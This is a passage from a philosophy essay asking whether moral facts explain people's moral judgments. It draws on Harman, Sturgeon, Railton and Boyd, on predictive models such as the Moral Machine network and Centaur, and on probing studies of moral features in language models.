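The researchers found out what the simpler model was missing by comparing it with the neural network, which received only a description of each dilemma and no principles. Comparing the simpler model with the raw data would have been misleading, because some of the data were very noisy. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, although only 11 to 26% chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas. The network predicted 17% for that dilemma, which looks much more plausible. The researchers looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed and found that the simpler model needed a principle of saving humans before animals. After four rounds of such additions, the simpler model was as accurate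 as the network.

So moral principles do improve predictions here, if we start with a simple model. But Agrawal and colleagues also gave the network six comparisons that the website's designers built into the dilemmas, such as humans against animals and young against old. The comparisons helped when the network had few examples to learn from and made almost no difference when it had many, apparently because it had learned to make them itself. Whether a predictor needs a moral variable as an input can therefore depend on how much data it has. The experiment didn't test whether the network could predict as well without the comparisons it had learned.

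Each *fₘ* represents an observable feature of the scenario, such as whether the pedestrians are crossing against the signal, and each *λₘ* measures how much the players cared about that feature. Neither variable measures whether crossing illegally really gives someone a weaker claim to be saved, even though the researchers named their principles "deontological" after a family of moral theories.

For some of the weights, the difference between predicting choices and judging what is right is obvious. The comparisons also included men against women, fat people against fit people, and people of high status against people of low status. When participants in a new experiment chose whether to save a human or a dog, they saved criminals 11 to 28% less often than other humans. An accurate model of these choices has to treat criminals differently, but this is no evidence that a criminal's life is worth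 less. The researchers describe the participants' choices as dehumanization.

The choices in the Moral Machine were also hypothetical. People clicked on what a car ought to do, so the results show more about what people say is right than about what they would do at the wheel.

### Centaur

Centaur, a more recent model, predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on text versions of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. This training penalized the model only for errors in predicting people's choices, so it didn't have to learn to predict the instructions.

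Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 on participants whose choices were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to what people chose, while the others gave 56 or 57%.

Most of the experiments were about learning and decision-making, such as choosing which slot machine to play. But the researchers also tested Centaur on kinds of experiment missing from its training, including one on moral decision-making. They report that it predicted people's choices well in all of them, and that smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent.

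This doesn't show that Centaur needed any moral variable. The information it used in the moral experiment probably came from Llama's training on ordinary text. Testing whether Centaur needed that information would require ablation, and Binz and colleagues leave the study of its internal workings to future work.

One check in Binz, Akata and colleagues' preprint *Centaur* (2024) shows how much a predictor can gain from knowing about the person. In two experiments, on gambles and on whether to wait for a reward, the researchers could estimate the best possible accuracy for a model that treats every choice separately. The Centaur model beat this estimate because it also had the participant's earlier choices. Without them, it did only about as well as the psychologists' models and reached roughly half of the estimated limit. Some people like risk more than others, and their earlier choices provide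 evidence of this that the gamble itself does not.

Critics doubt that Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior without modeling cognition, because it doesn't propose a mechanism for how people make choices. On this view, Centaur would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from humans. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that several cognitive scientists doubted both that Centaur imitates human thinking and that its results would generalize.

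The criticism seems right about Centaur itself, but a model that predicts choices without explaining them can still help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues used Centaur for this, as Agrawal and colleagues had used their network. In one experiment, people chose between products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. The researchers began with a simple rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, which led them to a better rule, in which people weigh both considerations at once. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, the improved rule 71.7 and Centaur 72.5.

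The improved rule matters more than Centaur for an indispensability argument because people can read it and work out what it commits us to. It commits us to products, ratings and people who weigh the ratings in a certain way. If researchers did the same with a moral experiment, they would get a list of variables. A realist would need at least one of those variables to describe whether the act was right or wrong, not just what people thought of it.

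### Reporting a real crime

Laboratory choices differ greatly from the decision to turn in a brother. According to *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, research on people fits the pattern that the models predicted. In 2013 the psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young identified loyalty as a major factor in decisions not to report wrongdoing. In 2023 Matthew West, Jessica Huff and Bailey Saldana found that bystanders report less when they are close to the offender. Such evidence links moral concerns to conduct, but it doesn't show how much a measure of those concerns improves prediction.

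Among the variables in these studies, a witness's loyalty is a moral attitude, and her closeness to the offender is a fact about their relationship. Severity comes closest to describing how wrong the act is, since stealing $20,000 is usually worse than stealing $20. But the sum stolen is a non-moral fact, and a predictor can use it without any assumption about whether theft is wrong.

Researchers could test whether wrongness itself improves predictions. They could give a predictor the details of each crime, the witness's relationship to the offender and a measure of how much she values loyalty and fairness, then add a score for how wrong the crime was and see whether the predictions improved. But a score from a panel of raters would record the raters' attitudes, and it might help only because the witness shares them. A score from a moral theory, such as one that counts the total harm, would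 summarize non-moral facts, and people who reject the theory would deny that it measured wrongness at all.

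## Whether moral attitudes are enough to explain what people say and do

A panel's scores for wrongness may reflect only the raters' attitudes. Harman (1977) had a similar suspicion about moral opinions in general. In *Ethics and observation*, he asked whether we can test moral principles against the world, as scientists test theirs, or only against our own moral sense.

He first grants that people do, in a sense, observe wrongness. He defines an observation as any belief that someone forms directly from perception, without conscious reasoning, and he thinks that background theory shapes all such beliefs. To see children setting fire to a cat, one must already know something about children, cats and gasoline. So someone who turns a corner, sees the fire and immediately thinks "That's wrong" has made a moral observation. Similarly, a physicist may see a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device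 in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and immediately think "There goes a proton".

The two cases differ in what explains each observer's thought. A proton crossed the chamber and left a trail, light from the trail reached the physicist's eye, and his training led him to think of a proton. We need the proton to explain his thought, because he had the same training a minute earlier, when he had no such thought. Harman adds that if the physicist's psychology alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

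In the other case, the children lit the gasoline, the observer saw the fire, and her moral outlook led her to think that the act was wrong. To explain her thought, we need the children, the fire and her outlook. But we don't seem to have to assume that the act really was wrong, since her outlook would produce the thought whether or not the thought was true. So her thought is evidence about her, but apparently not about moral facts.

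A realist may object that someone who sees children burning a cat observes the wrongness itself. Harman answers that "observation" can mean either what someone observes or the event of her observing it. The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong may explain why the act is wrong, but it doesn't explain why the thought occurred to her. He also considers children who burn the cat because it is wrong. Even then, he argues, their belief that it is wrong explains their act.

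Numbers do better by this standard, although they can't cause thoughts either. Much like Quine, Harman thinks observations support mathematics indirectly, because physicists use it to explain what they observe. He finds no comparable support for ethics, because nobody seems to need a purely moral assumption to explain why anyone observed anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, Harman himself believed in moral facts that depend on people's own aims. He challenged anyone who believes in moral facts of any kind to show how those facts relate to the non-moral facts that already seem to explain everything we observe, and he suspected that someone might manage it.

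### What the training text records

When the woman's words end up in a model's training data, they record that she judged the act wrong. Her judging it wrong is an observation in Harman's second sense, and training rewards the model for predicting this event whether or not she judged correctly.

Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgments, was trained on a collection of people's judgments called the Norm Bank. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics objected to the narrow range of people behind the data. They also objected that Delphi was presented as a future source of moral judgment when it only represented the Norm Bank. A general language model learns from the same kind of material, mixed with text on other subjects. Yu and colleagues took the match between their text-only models and people's labels as a sign that the models' moral concepts have the same structure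 as human judgment.

A physicist's notebook also records judgments. A network trained to predict such notebooks might need a feature for "the physicist thinks there is a proton", but this need alone wouldn't show that there are protons. We believe in protons because the notebooks would be very hard to explain without them. Physicists with different expectations and different instruments keep recording consistent results. So a network's success in predicting judgments doesn't settle what explains them, whether they are about protons or wrongness.

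### A worked example of screening off

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts and that people are good at recognizing them. Half the acts in some collection are wrong (*W*). A witness believes that an act is wrong (*B*) with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. She condemns the act aloud (*R*) with probability 0.8 if she believes it is wrong and 0.1 if she doesn't. Then

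P(*R* | *W*) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P(*R* | not *W*) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

and she condemns 45% of acts overall.

We can measure how uncertain a prediction is with the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Before a predictor knows anything about the act, its uncertainty about condemnation is *H*(0.45), or 0.99 bits. If it learns whether the act is wrong, the uncertainty becomes *H*(0.73) = 0.84 half the time and *H*(0.17) = 0.66 the other half, an average of 0.75. So *W* provides about 0.24 bits of information about *R*. The same calculation for the witness's belief gives about 0.40 bits.

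| What the predictor knows | Probability of condemnation | Information about *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0 |
| Whether the act is wrong | 0.73 or 0.17 | 0.24 bits |
| Whether she believes it is wrong | 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.40 bits |
| Both | 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.40 bits |

The last two rows are the same because the probability of condemnation is 0.8 whenever the witness believes the act is wrong, whether or not she is right. Statisticians say that *B* screens off *W* from *R*, meaning that once we know *B*, *W* adds nothing to the prediction. But *B* still adds about 0.15 bits to a prediction that already uses *W*, because the witness is sometimes mistaken about whether the act is wrong. So even in an imaginary world with moral facts, where people recognize them nine times out of ten, a good enough measure of attitudes makes wrongness useless for predicting what people say.

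That doesn't show that wrongness explains nothing. The physicist's belief also screens off the proton from what he writes in his notebook, and nobody gives up protons for that reason. A cause that works through an intermediate step can always drop out of the prediction once we know that step. The test is whether we need the earlier cause to explain the intermediate step, as we need the proton to explain the physicist's belief. Harman claims that the fire and the woman's upbringing explain her belief without *W*. The arithmetic can't settle whether he is right, because the example assumed the link between *W* and *B*.

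In practice, a predictor never sees the witness's belief directly. Suppose it has only a questionnaire that reports her belief correctly four times out of five. The questionnaire provides about 0.13 bits, and learning *W* then adds another 0.14. So if a wrongness score improves predictions even after researchers control for attitudes, the reason may be only that they measured the attitudes badly. *W* would also add the same 0.14 bits if it meant "most people would condemn this" and had the same probabilities.

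### "Wrong" and "witch"

The earlier example of the seventeenth-century witch trial has the same structure. We can explain why the villagers accuse a poor widow without supposing that anyone is a witch. They accuse her because they believe she is a witch, and they believe this because of her quarrels with her neighbors, some dead cattle and last Sunday's sermon.

The most obvious difference between witchcraft and wrongness is that science has replaced witchcraft as an explanation but hasn't replaced wrongness. Villagers used witchcraft to explain why cattle died, and disease explains that better. But this helps moral realists only a little, since wrongness may lack a replacement simply because it never explained anything. In that case, we can't justify believing in wrongness by what it explains, as we can with protons.

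A better answer is to ask what we would stop believing in once we knew all the facts. After learning that the accused women had no powers, we say that there were no witches, not that witches turned out to be quarrelsome widows. But suppose we learned that every act people call wrong after careful thought causes suffering that nothing justifies. Most of us would go on calling those acts wrong, and some would say that we had found out what wrongness is. Likewise, when chemists found out that water is H₂O, nobody concluded that there was no water.

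Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, explains why this kind of answer meets Harman's challenge. For example, if rightness just is the property of satisfying people's preferences as far as possible, it doesn't need to explain anything extra to deserve a place in our account of the world, because preferences and their satisfaction already explain a lot of what people do. A naturalist would still need to give a reason for choosing this property over its rivals, such as what a fully informed community would approve of.

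An error theorist can reply that calling an act "wrong" also implies something as doubtful as the power to cast spells. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral claims imply that acts can give people reasons regardless of what they want, and he doubted that anything can do this. If this is an essential part of what "wrong" means, then showing that the acts people call wrong all cause unjustified suffering doesn't show that wrongness exists, any more than showing that accused women were all quarrelsome shows that witches exist. Harman also doubted that such reasons exist, but he didn't think moral claims had to imply them. So the comparison with witches depends partly on what people mean by "wrong", which may vary. Robust realists can't use the naturalist's answer in any case.

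Networks seem able to predict false beliefs while keeping track of what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, the researchers wrote false statements that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They read the models' hidden states with a probe for truth, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

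After further training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B passed as the character about 98% of the time. But the probe's score for the falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05, and prompting alone also changed the score little. Larger changes are possible, since training a model on harmful material raised the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may respond to something that correlates with truth, such as how often a statement appears in modern text.

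A moral realist would like to find the same arrangement for morality, with one feature that represents what the planter approves of and a second, stable feature that represents whether the sale is wrong.

### Communities with opposed moral views

Researchers could look for the second feature by giving a network text from two communities that disagree about which acts are wrong. They would first find a moral feature using acts that both communities condemn, such as lying to a friend for money, and then measure it on acts that only one condemns, in passages that otherwise describe the same events. The feature follows the community if it is strong in one community's writing and weak in the other's, and stays fixed if it is equally strong in both.

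Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, came close to running this test. They trained three kinds of classifier to tell acceptable from unacceptable actions using a model's hidden states, on pairs such as truthfully telling a supervisor that one is sick versus falsely claiming to be sick to avoid a shift. The model had no instructions about whom to imitate, and the classifiers were about 99% accurate on new pairs. They then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, and applied the unchanged classifiers to 300 actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion and gun ownership.

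For stances that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21%, depending on the classifier, when the model was responding as a liberal, and 67 to 97% when it was responding as a conservative. The classifiers stayed accurate under both instructions on ordinary actions, such as lying about being sick.

So the reading changed with the community where the communities disagree and stayed the same where they agree. We would expect this if the reading represents the attitudes of whoever the model is imitating. The cases where it stayed the same don't help us choose between facts and attitudes, because liberals and conservatives both disapprove of lying to get out of work.

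The changes also resembled real differences in how the two groups write. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how 33 contrasts, such as good against bad and soft against hard, lined up with one another under each instruction. They made the same measurements on much simpler models they trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across eight models, the differences between the two instructions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the two bodies of text. With no instruction, the first model they studied classed most of the disputed liberal stances as acceptable. A liberal researcher who looked only at this default reading might easily have thought it tracked moral facts.

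Other studies also find directions whose scores change with the speaker. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the choices Google's Gemma-3-27B made between pairs of tasks when responding as its usual self. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than matching harmless ones. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character, the same probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A control that used only the content of the conversation, read by a separate model, still scored the harmless tasks higher. The probe's direction therefore seems to represent what the current character favors, and the researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters.

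In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's representations of yes-or-no questions about ethics, then told the model that it was "opposite day". Within a few exchanges, the classifier labeled the unethical answers as ethical. The researchers suspect that the direction the classifier used never represented ethics, only which answer the model was supposed to give. This is a third possibility besides moral facts and moral attitudes, and a test with opposed communities would have to rule it out.

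These results don't show that there are no moral facts. Kozlowski and colleagues ran the same test on truth, using claims about topics such as election fraud and climate change, and those readings also shifted with the political instruction. But whether there was massive fraud in the 2020 election doesn't depend on whom a model is imitating. If a feature follows the community, it is no evidence for a fact that is independent of the community, but a realist can still believe in that fact on other grounds.

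A feature that stayed fixed across communities would be hard to interpret. It might represent the attitude of the majority, who wrote most of the training text, or the model might be unable to tell the communities apart. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared models with international surveys and found that the models often understated how much moral views differ between countries. Researchers who found a fixed feature would therefore also have to check that the model accurately predicts each community's verdicts.

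*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that people made similar choices in the driverless-car dilemmas whatever their politics, while the models' choices diverged sharply when researchers gave them political personas. A feature that responds to an instruction to be conservative may therefore track a stereotype of conservatives rather than their actual views. Testing the feature on writing by members of each community would be safer than relying on instructions. Models may also handle playing a conservative differently from reading one, and predicting people's words involves both.

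A realist should hope to find a feature that doesn't follow the majority's moral attitudes. Suppose researchers trained a model only on the writing of people who approved of slavery, and found a feature that was strongly active for theft, cruelty and slave auctions, although nothing in the text condemned the auctions. The majority's attitude couldn't explain that. But the feature might represent suffering, which a planter could reveal in his letters without meaning to, so the realist would have to show that it was also active for wrongs that cause no suffering.

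The models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which were trained only on Polish text written before 1918, would suit a test of this kind, but their output is not very encouraging. When the researchers gave the larger model the phrase about the "Jewish question" in Galicia, it imitated a demographic study and made up the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews but a total of only 82,000 for the whole province. However, training rewards output, and a feature could in principle diverge from it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves comparing moral directions across models trained on different languages to future work.

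### The things people value

A moral attitude is usually about something other than itself. The woman is horrified by the cat's pain, so to predict her, a network needs information about pain as well as horror. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things humans value. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if, roughly, many different kinds of mind would arrive at it when they tried to summarize the world. He thinks the things humans value are natural abstractions, or at least that we express our values in terms of them, but he has called himself agnostic about whether the values themselves are.

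In a discussion of Wentworth's claim, another contributor compared the shape of a sphere with that of a human body. Most alien civilizations would have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the human shape on their own. Any civilization that dealt with humans, however, would soon develop a shorthand for it. Human values may be like this. A network that learns from human writing would then form a compact representation of what humans condemn, because humans appear so often in that writing, and we could infer from the representation that humans condemn certain things.

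If wrongness were more like a sphere, a learner that had never been exposed to human opinions might form the concept too. Such a learner, trained perhaps on recordings of animals, could plausibly form a concept of injury, but it is much less clear that it would group injury with theft and broken promises, as people do when they call them all wrong. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but he isn't very confident of this and allows that they may be natural only in a world made up mostly of human minds.

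He has also suggested a quick first check of whether people can usually grasp a concept from a few examples, without a formal definition. He thinks human values obviously pass. But villagers could probably teach a child what they meant by "witch" from a few examples, so a concept can pass even if it applies to nothing.

### Evidence without explanation

Harman's argument assumes that an observation supports only what helps to explain it. *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions* (Pust 2001) spells out this assumption as the principle that a person is justified in believing only claims about which judgments she makes and claims that are part of the best explanation of why she makes them.

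Pust applies this to judgments about justification itself. Psychologists might explain why people call some beliefs justified by supposing that people carry a mental list of good and bad ways to form a belief and compare each case with it. This explanation doesn't require any belief to actually be justified. By the assumption, then, we aren't justified in believing any claim about justification, including the assumption itself. Pust concludes that arguments like Harman's are self-defeating.

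The objection is strong against such a broad principle, but a critic of moral facts needs only Sober's point that evidence favors neither of two hypotheses if it is equally probable on both. That point doesn't require a general theory of when beliefs are justified.

McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, also denies that a claim must explain an observation to be confirmed by it. In an example from Schechter, someone who sees a pot of water on a hot stove can know that the water will boil, although the boiling hasn't happened yet and so can't explain what that person sees or believes. McGrath concludes that observations can support moral claims as they support scientific ones, even if moral facts cause nothing.

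The numbers from the worked example show how this could work for wrongness. Before we hear from the witness, the probability that the act is wrong is 0.5. If she condemns it, the probability becomes

P(*W* | *R*) = (0.5 × 0.73) / 0.45 ≈ 0.81

Her condemnation is therefore good evidence that the act is wrong, even though, given her belief, the act's wrongness doesn't change how likely she is to condemn it. McGrath's conclusion seems right for anyone who already accepts that people's moral beliefs correlate with the moral facts.

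But the calculation depends on the assumption that the witness recognizes wrongness nine times out of ten. A villager who thought that accusers recognized witches nine times out of ten could do the same sum and become more confident with every accusation. To use people's condemnation as evidence that there are moral facts at all, a realist needs a separate reason to think that moral beliefs correlate with moral facts. The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman that moral facts do help to explain what people think and do. If he is right, realists have such a reason.

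## Whether moral facts explain what people think and do

Sturgeon's reply to Harman, from the 1980s, relies on a kind of explanation that historians and biographers often give. Sturgeon thinks Hitler's moral depravity helps explain why he ordered the murder of millions of people. It also helps explain why we believe he was depraved, since we formed that belief by learning what he did. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), a set of course notes on the debate, lists two more of his examples. In the first, Midshipman Woodworth failed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47, because he was "no damned good". The second concerns why strong and widespread moral opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America,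 although slavery was ancient and existed throughout the New World. Part of Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

Harman can accept that people talk like this. He can say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his orders, and that calling those beliefs and desires depraved judges them without explaining the orders any further.

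### Imagining the moral fact away

Sturgeon proposed a test for cases like these, described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, then the fact would still have held, and we could have explained it just as well, if the assumption had been false. So we suppose for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, imagine that one of them did not hold, and consider what else would change.

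If Hitler had not been depraved, something non-moral about him would also have been different, because moral facts supervene on non-moral ones. He would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandizement that led to his orders, so he would not have given them, and we would probably not think him depraved. Likewise, if the children had not been treating the cat wrongly, they would have been doing something else to it, such as petting it, and the observer would not have thought "That's wrong". Both moral facts therefore pass the test, though others might fail it. Someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good would have condemned the petting too, so the wrongness of burning the cat doesn't explain her judgment.

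Harman may instead have been asking what the observer would think if we removed only the wrongness and kept every non-moral fact as it was, so that the children still burned the cat. The observer would have exactly the same thought. Sturgeon grants this but replies that the same problem arises in physics. If a physicist's background theory were so mistaken that trails like the one she saw didn't indicate protons, she would still see the trail and think "proton".

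That reply is fair, but the cases differ. A trail can appear without a proton, and further experiments could expose the mistake of attributing it to one. If supervenience holds, no experiment could do this for wrongness, since we can't change whether an act is wrong without also changing its non-moral features.

A more serious problem is that things with no explanatory role can pass the test. Suppose a sniper fires at night, the muzzle flashes, and a man across the valley dies. If there had been no flash, there would have been no shot, and the man would have lived. The flash therefore passes the test, but it didn't cause the death. The shot caused both, just as falling air pressure causes both the barometer's reading and the storm. We can show that the flash plays no role in the death by fitting the rifle with a device that hides it, since the man will still die. We can't run the same check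 on Hitler's depravity, because we can't remove it and leave his hatred in place.

Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so we can't separate his depravity from them as we can separate a flash from a bullet. A hurricane may be a better comparison. If its winds tear the roof off a house, then the hurricane tore it off, because the hurricane consists of those winds. Similarly, if Hitler's depravity consisted of his beliefs and desires, then it did whatever they did.

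But an error theorist denies that there is any depravity for non-moral facts to constitute, and a robust realist thinks depravity is something over and above those facts. The test can't show that either is wrong, because it assumes that there are moral facts and that they vary with the non-moral ones. It does show that a naturalist's position is consistent. Field (2010) concludes that Harman won this exchange and that Sturgeon needed another reply, then considers one from the philosophy of mind.

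### Explaining with temperature and with injustice

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called this kind of explanation a program explanation in 1990. Suppose a glass container cracks because the water in it is at 100 °C. A process explanation, in their terms, would list the particular molecules that cracked the glass and their momentum. A program explanation would cite the temperature, which ensures that some molecules or other will crack the glass but doesn't push on it in addition to them. It contains information that the list leaves out, because it implies that if those molecules had been elsewhere in the water, others would have cracked the glass.

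This also helps with the worry that such causes compete. If the molecules were enough to crack the glass, the temperature may seem to have had no effect, unless the two were independent causes, like two fatal bullets that hit the same prisoner. The philosopher Karen Bennett has pointed out that two causes are independent in this way only if either would have produced the effect without the other, as either bullet would have killed the prisoner. But the water can't have those molecules moving in that way without being at that temperature, so the two causes don't compete. If the non-moral facts guarantee the moral ones, the same is true of Hitler's psychology and his depravity. This removes an objection to moral explanations but doesn't show that any of them are true.

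The usual moral example comes from David Brink, who wrote in 1989 about protest in South Africa under apartheid. Particular laws and customs provoked the protests, but slightly different ones would have provoked protests too. Brink argues that what all these possible regimes have in common therefore explains the protests better. In *The Explanationist Argument for Moral Realism*, Neil Sinclair describes this common element as injustice, but says in a note that Brink's own term was "racial oppression".

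We can describe racial oppression without a moral verdict, as a minority's use of law and force to keep the majority from voting, moving freely and owning most of the land. All the alternative regimes have that in common, and it is enough to make protest likely. So the example shows that we need a general description to explain the protests, but not that the description has to be moral.

Alexander Miller worked out how program explanations might support moral realism and then rejected the idea. He thinks we should believe only in the properties that would appear in the world as seen by someone without our limitations. Such a being, like the unlimited predictor discussed earlier, would have no use for temperature. Mark Nelson and Paul Bloomfield have defended the argument against him. Sinclair suggests weakening the argument, so that an explanation that is good by our standards gives us only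 a reason to believe in what it mentions. That seems sensible, because Miller's standard, strictly applied, would rule out too much, including temperature.

Sinclair objects instead that the evidence consists entirely of sentences that people find informative. Suppose David uses "unjust" to express disapproval, and he disapproves of any regime with at least one of three non-moral features. When he says that injustice caused the protests, listeners who know his standards learn that the regime had at least one of these features, and that any of them would have led to protests. An expressivist can therefore accept that his explanation is a good one without believing that "unjust" refers to a moral property.

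Sinclair mentions that realists could respond by looking for people who give moral explanations while caring nothing about morality, since these people would have no disapproval to express. Peter Railton had already described such a person in *Moral Realism* (1986). His Knave, borrowed from Hume, cheats whenever it suits him. But the Knave distinguishes institutions that really are just from those that people merely regard as just, because his schemes depend on knowing the difference. If he succeeds partly because he makes this distinction correctly, his talk of justice is hard to interpret as approval, or as a report of what other people approve of.

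A network could be an indifferent user of the same kind if it had a feature for injustice that helped it predict riots and stayed the same whoever was speaking. The features in the political experiments of Kozlowski and colleagues are not an example, because they changed with the speaker.

### Discontent

Harman's argument is strongest where moral facts could affect people only through their moral beliefs. Railton describes how moral facts could have effects even if no one believed in them. He requires any fact that a realist posits to exist whether or not we think it does, and to be something we can interact with so that it shapes what we think and do.

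Railton begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie is traveling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton says that something is good for Lonnie if a fully informed and rational version of Lonnie would want him to seek it. Here, that is clear liquids. By chance Lonnie buys a lukewarm 7-Up, drinks several more and wakes up feeling better. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill. Facts about his body have changed his wants, although he may never have had an opinion about dehydration.

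An "ought" can also help explain an event. A builder might say that a roof collapsed because its rafters ought to have been thicker. This "ought" depends on the aim of keeping roofs up, and the explanation works because snow brings down roofs whose rafters are thinner than they ought to be.

Railton proposes that the standard for morality is what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone were fully informed. A society that gives little weight to some group's interests falls short of this standard, and he expects it to have a potential for unrest. Even while all its members, including that group, believe the society is just, morale may fall and people may stop respecting authority. Their discontent may later help to explain why they come to believe the society is unjust. They may then press for change, and if they succeed, the society's norms will move closer to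 the standard.

Railton expects at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilize. He notes that people may have learned not to want what would be good for them, may be too scattered to organize, or may face overwhelming force. He also points out that plantation slavery in the New World emerged late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

He mentions three patterns that seem to fit his theory. Moral concern has widened from the tribe to the species, and people have increasingly tied moral principles to human interests rather than to divine commands or codes of honor. Third, he expects norms to come closest to his standard where almost anyone can hurt almost anyone else, which would explain why prohibitions on theft, aggression and breaking promises are older and more stable than prohibitions on slavery or caste. The third pattern is the most useful for testing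 the theory, because it predicts where norms should be good as well as when they should improve.

The mechanism doesn't obviously favour equal concern, though. Planters could organize too, and did so much more easily than the people they enslaved, so the resulting norms may reflect who can exert pressure. Railton admits that children and future generations can't mobilize, and says that other people must come to count those groups' interests among their own. The burning cat can't put pressure on anyone either, so the mechanism explains very little about the case that started this debate.

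Railton calls his history sketchy and one-sided, and he notes that it can't distinguish his standard from close rivals, such as one that counts only pleasure. He seems to have shown how a moral fact could explain something without the explanation depending on anyone's moral beliefs. His examples don't settle whether equal concern explains unrest better than hardship and the ability to organize do, which is a question for historians and social scientists.

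### Goodness as a cluster

Other naturalists identify goodness with different natural properties. Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), suggested that it is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, love, cooperation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. These tend to sustain one another. For example, people with friends find it easier to cooperate, and cooperation leads to new friendships. Mutual respect and democratic government help keep the cluster together. Boyd calls this homeostasis, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady.

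He compares goodness to a biological species. No single trait makes an animal a wolf, but interbreeding and shared ancestry keep the typical traits together, and a few animals will be hard to classify. Goodness could likewise be a real natural property without a neat definition.

If Boyd is right, a network would benefit from a general moral feature. A story that mentions one good in his cluster gives some evidence about the others, so a single feature would save the network from tracking each good separately. But goods can also support one another within a group that excludes everyone else. Planters had friendships, libraries and a strong sense of community, all of which depended on slavery. Boyd can say that such a society has only part of the cluster, since the enslaved people have so little of it. A feature learned from the planters' letters, however, might well represent the planters'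 part as the whole.

Sturgeon didn't think a naturalist had to identify goodness with something we can describe in other terms. If asked which natural property goodness is, the naturalist can reply that it is goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this as a coherent answer and reports that Jonathan Dancy calls the view "one-term naturalism". But the view gives researchers nothing to measure except people's judgments about what is good, so Railton's and Boyd's proposals are easier to test.

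### When belief does not screen off wrongness

In the earlier example, a witness's belief screened off the wrongness of an act, so the wrongness added nothing to predictions of what she would say. Railton's mechanism implies that belief doesn't always screen off wrongness. Suppose half the workplaces in a collection wrong their workers (*W*). As with the witness, a worker believes that she is being wronged (*B*) with probability 0.9 if she is and 0.1 if she isn't. Let *R* now mean that she resists, by complaining, working slowly or quitting.

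| Believes she is wronged | Is wronged | Share of cases | Probability of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 5% | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 5% | 0.4 |
| No | No | 45% | 0.05 |

A worker who doesn't think she is being wronged is eight times as likely to resist if she is. To see how much this helps a predictor, we first work out the probability of *R* from belief alone:

P(*R* | *B*) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

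P(*R* | not *B*) = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085

The remaining uncertainty is *H*(0.87) = 0.56 bits half the time and *H*(0.085) = 0.42 bits the other half, an average of 0.49 bits. If the predictor also knows *W*, the average over the four rows of the table is 0.44 bits. So wrongness adds about 0.05 bits of information, compared with 0.51 bits from belief.

Wrongness adds little because it agrees with belief in 90% of cases. Railton is more interested in societies where people don't notice that they are being wronged. If wronged workers recognized it only three times out of ten, and the other numbers stayed the same, wrongness would add about 0.13 bits.

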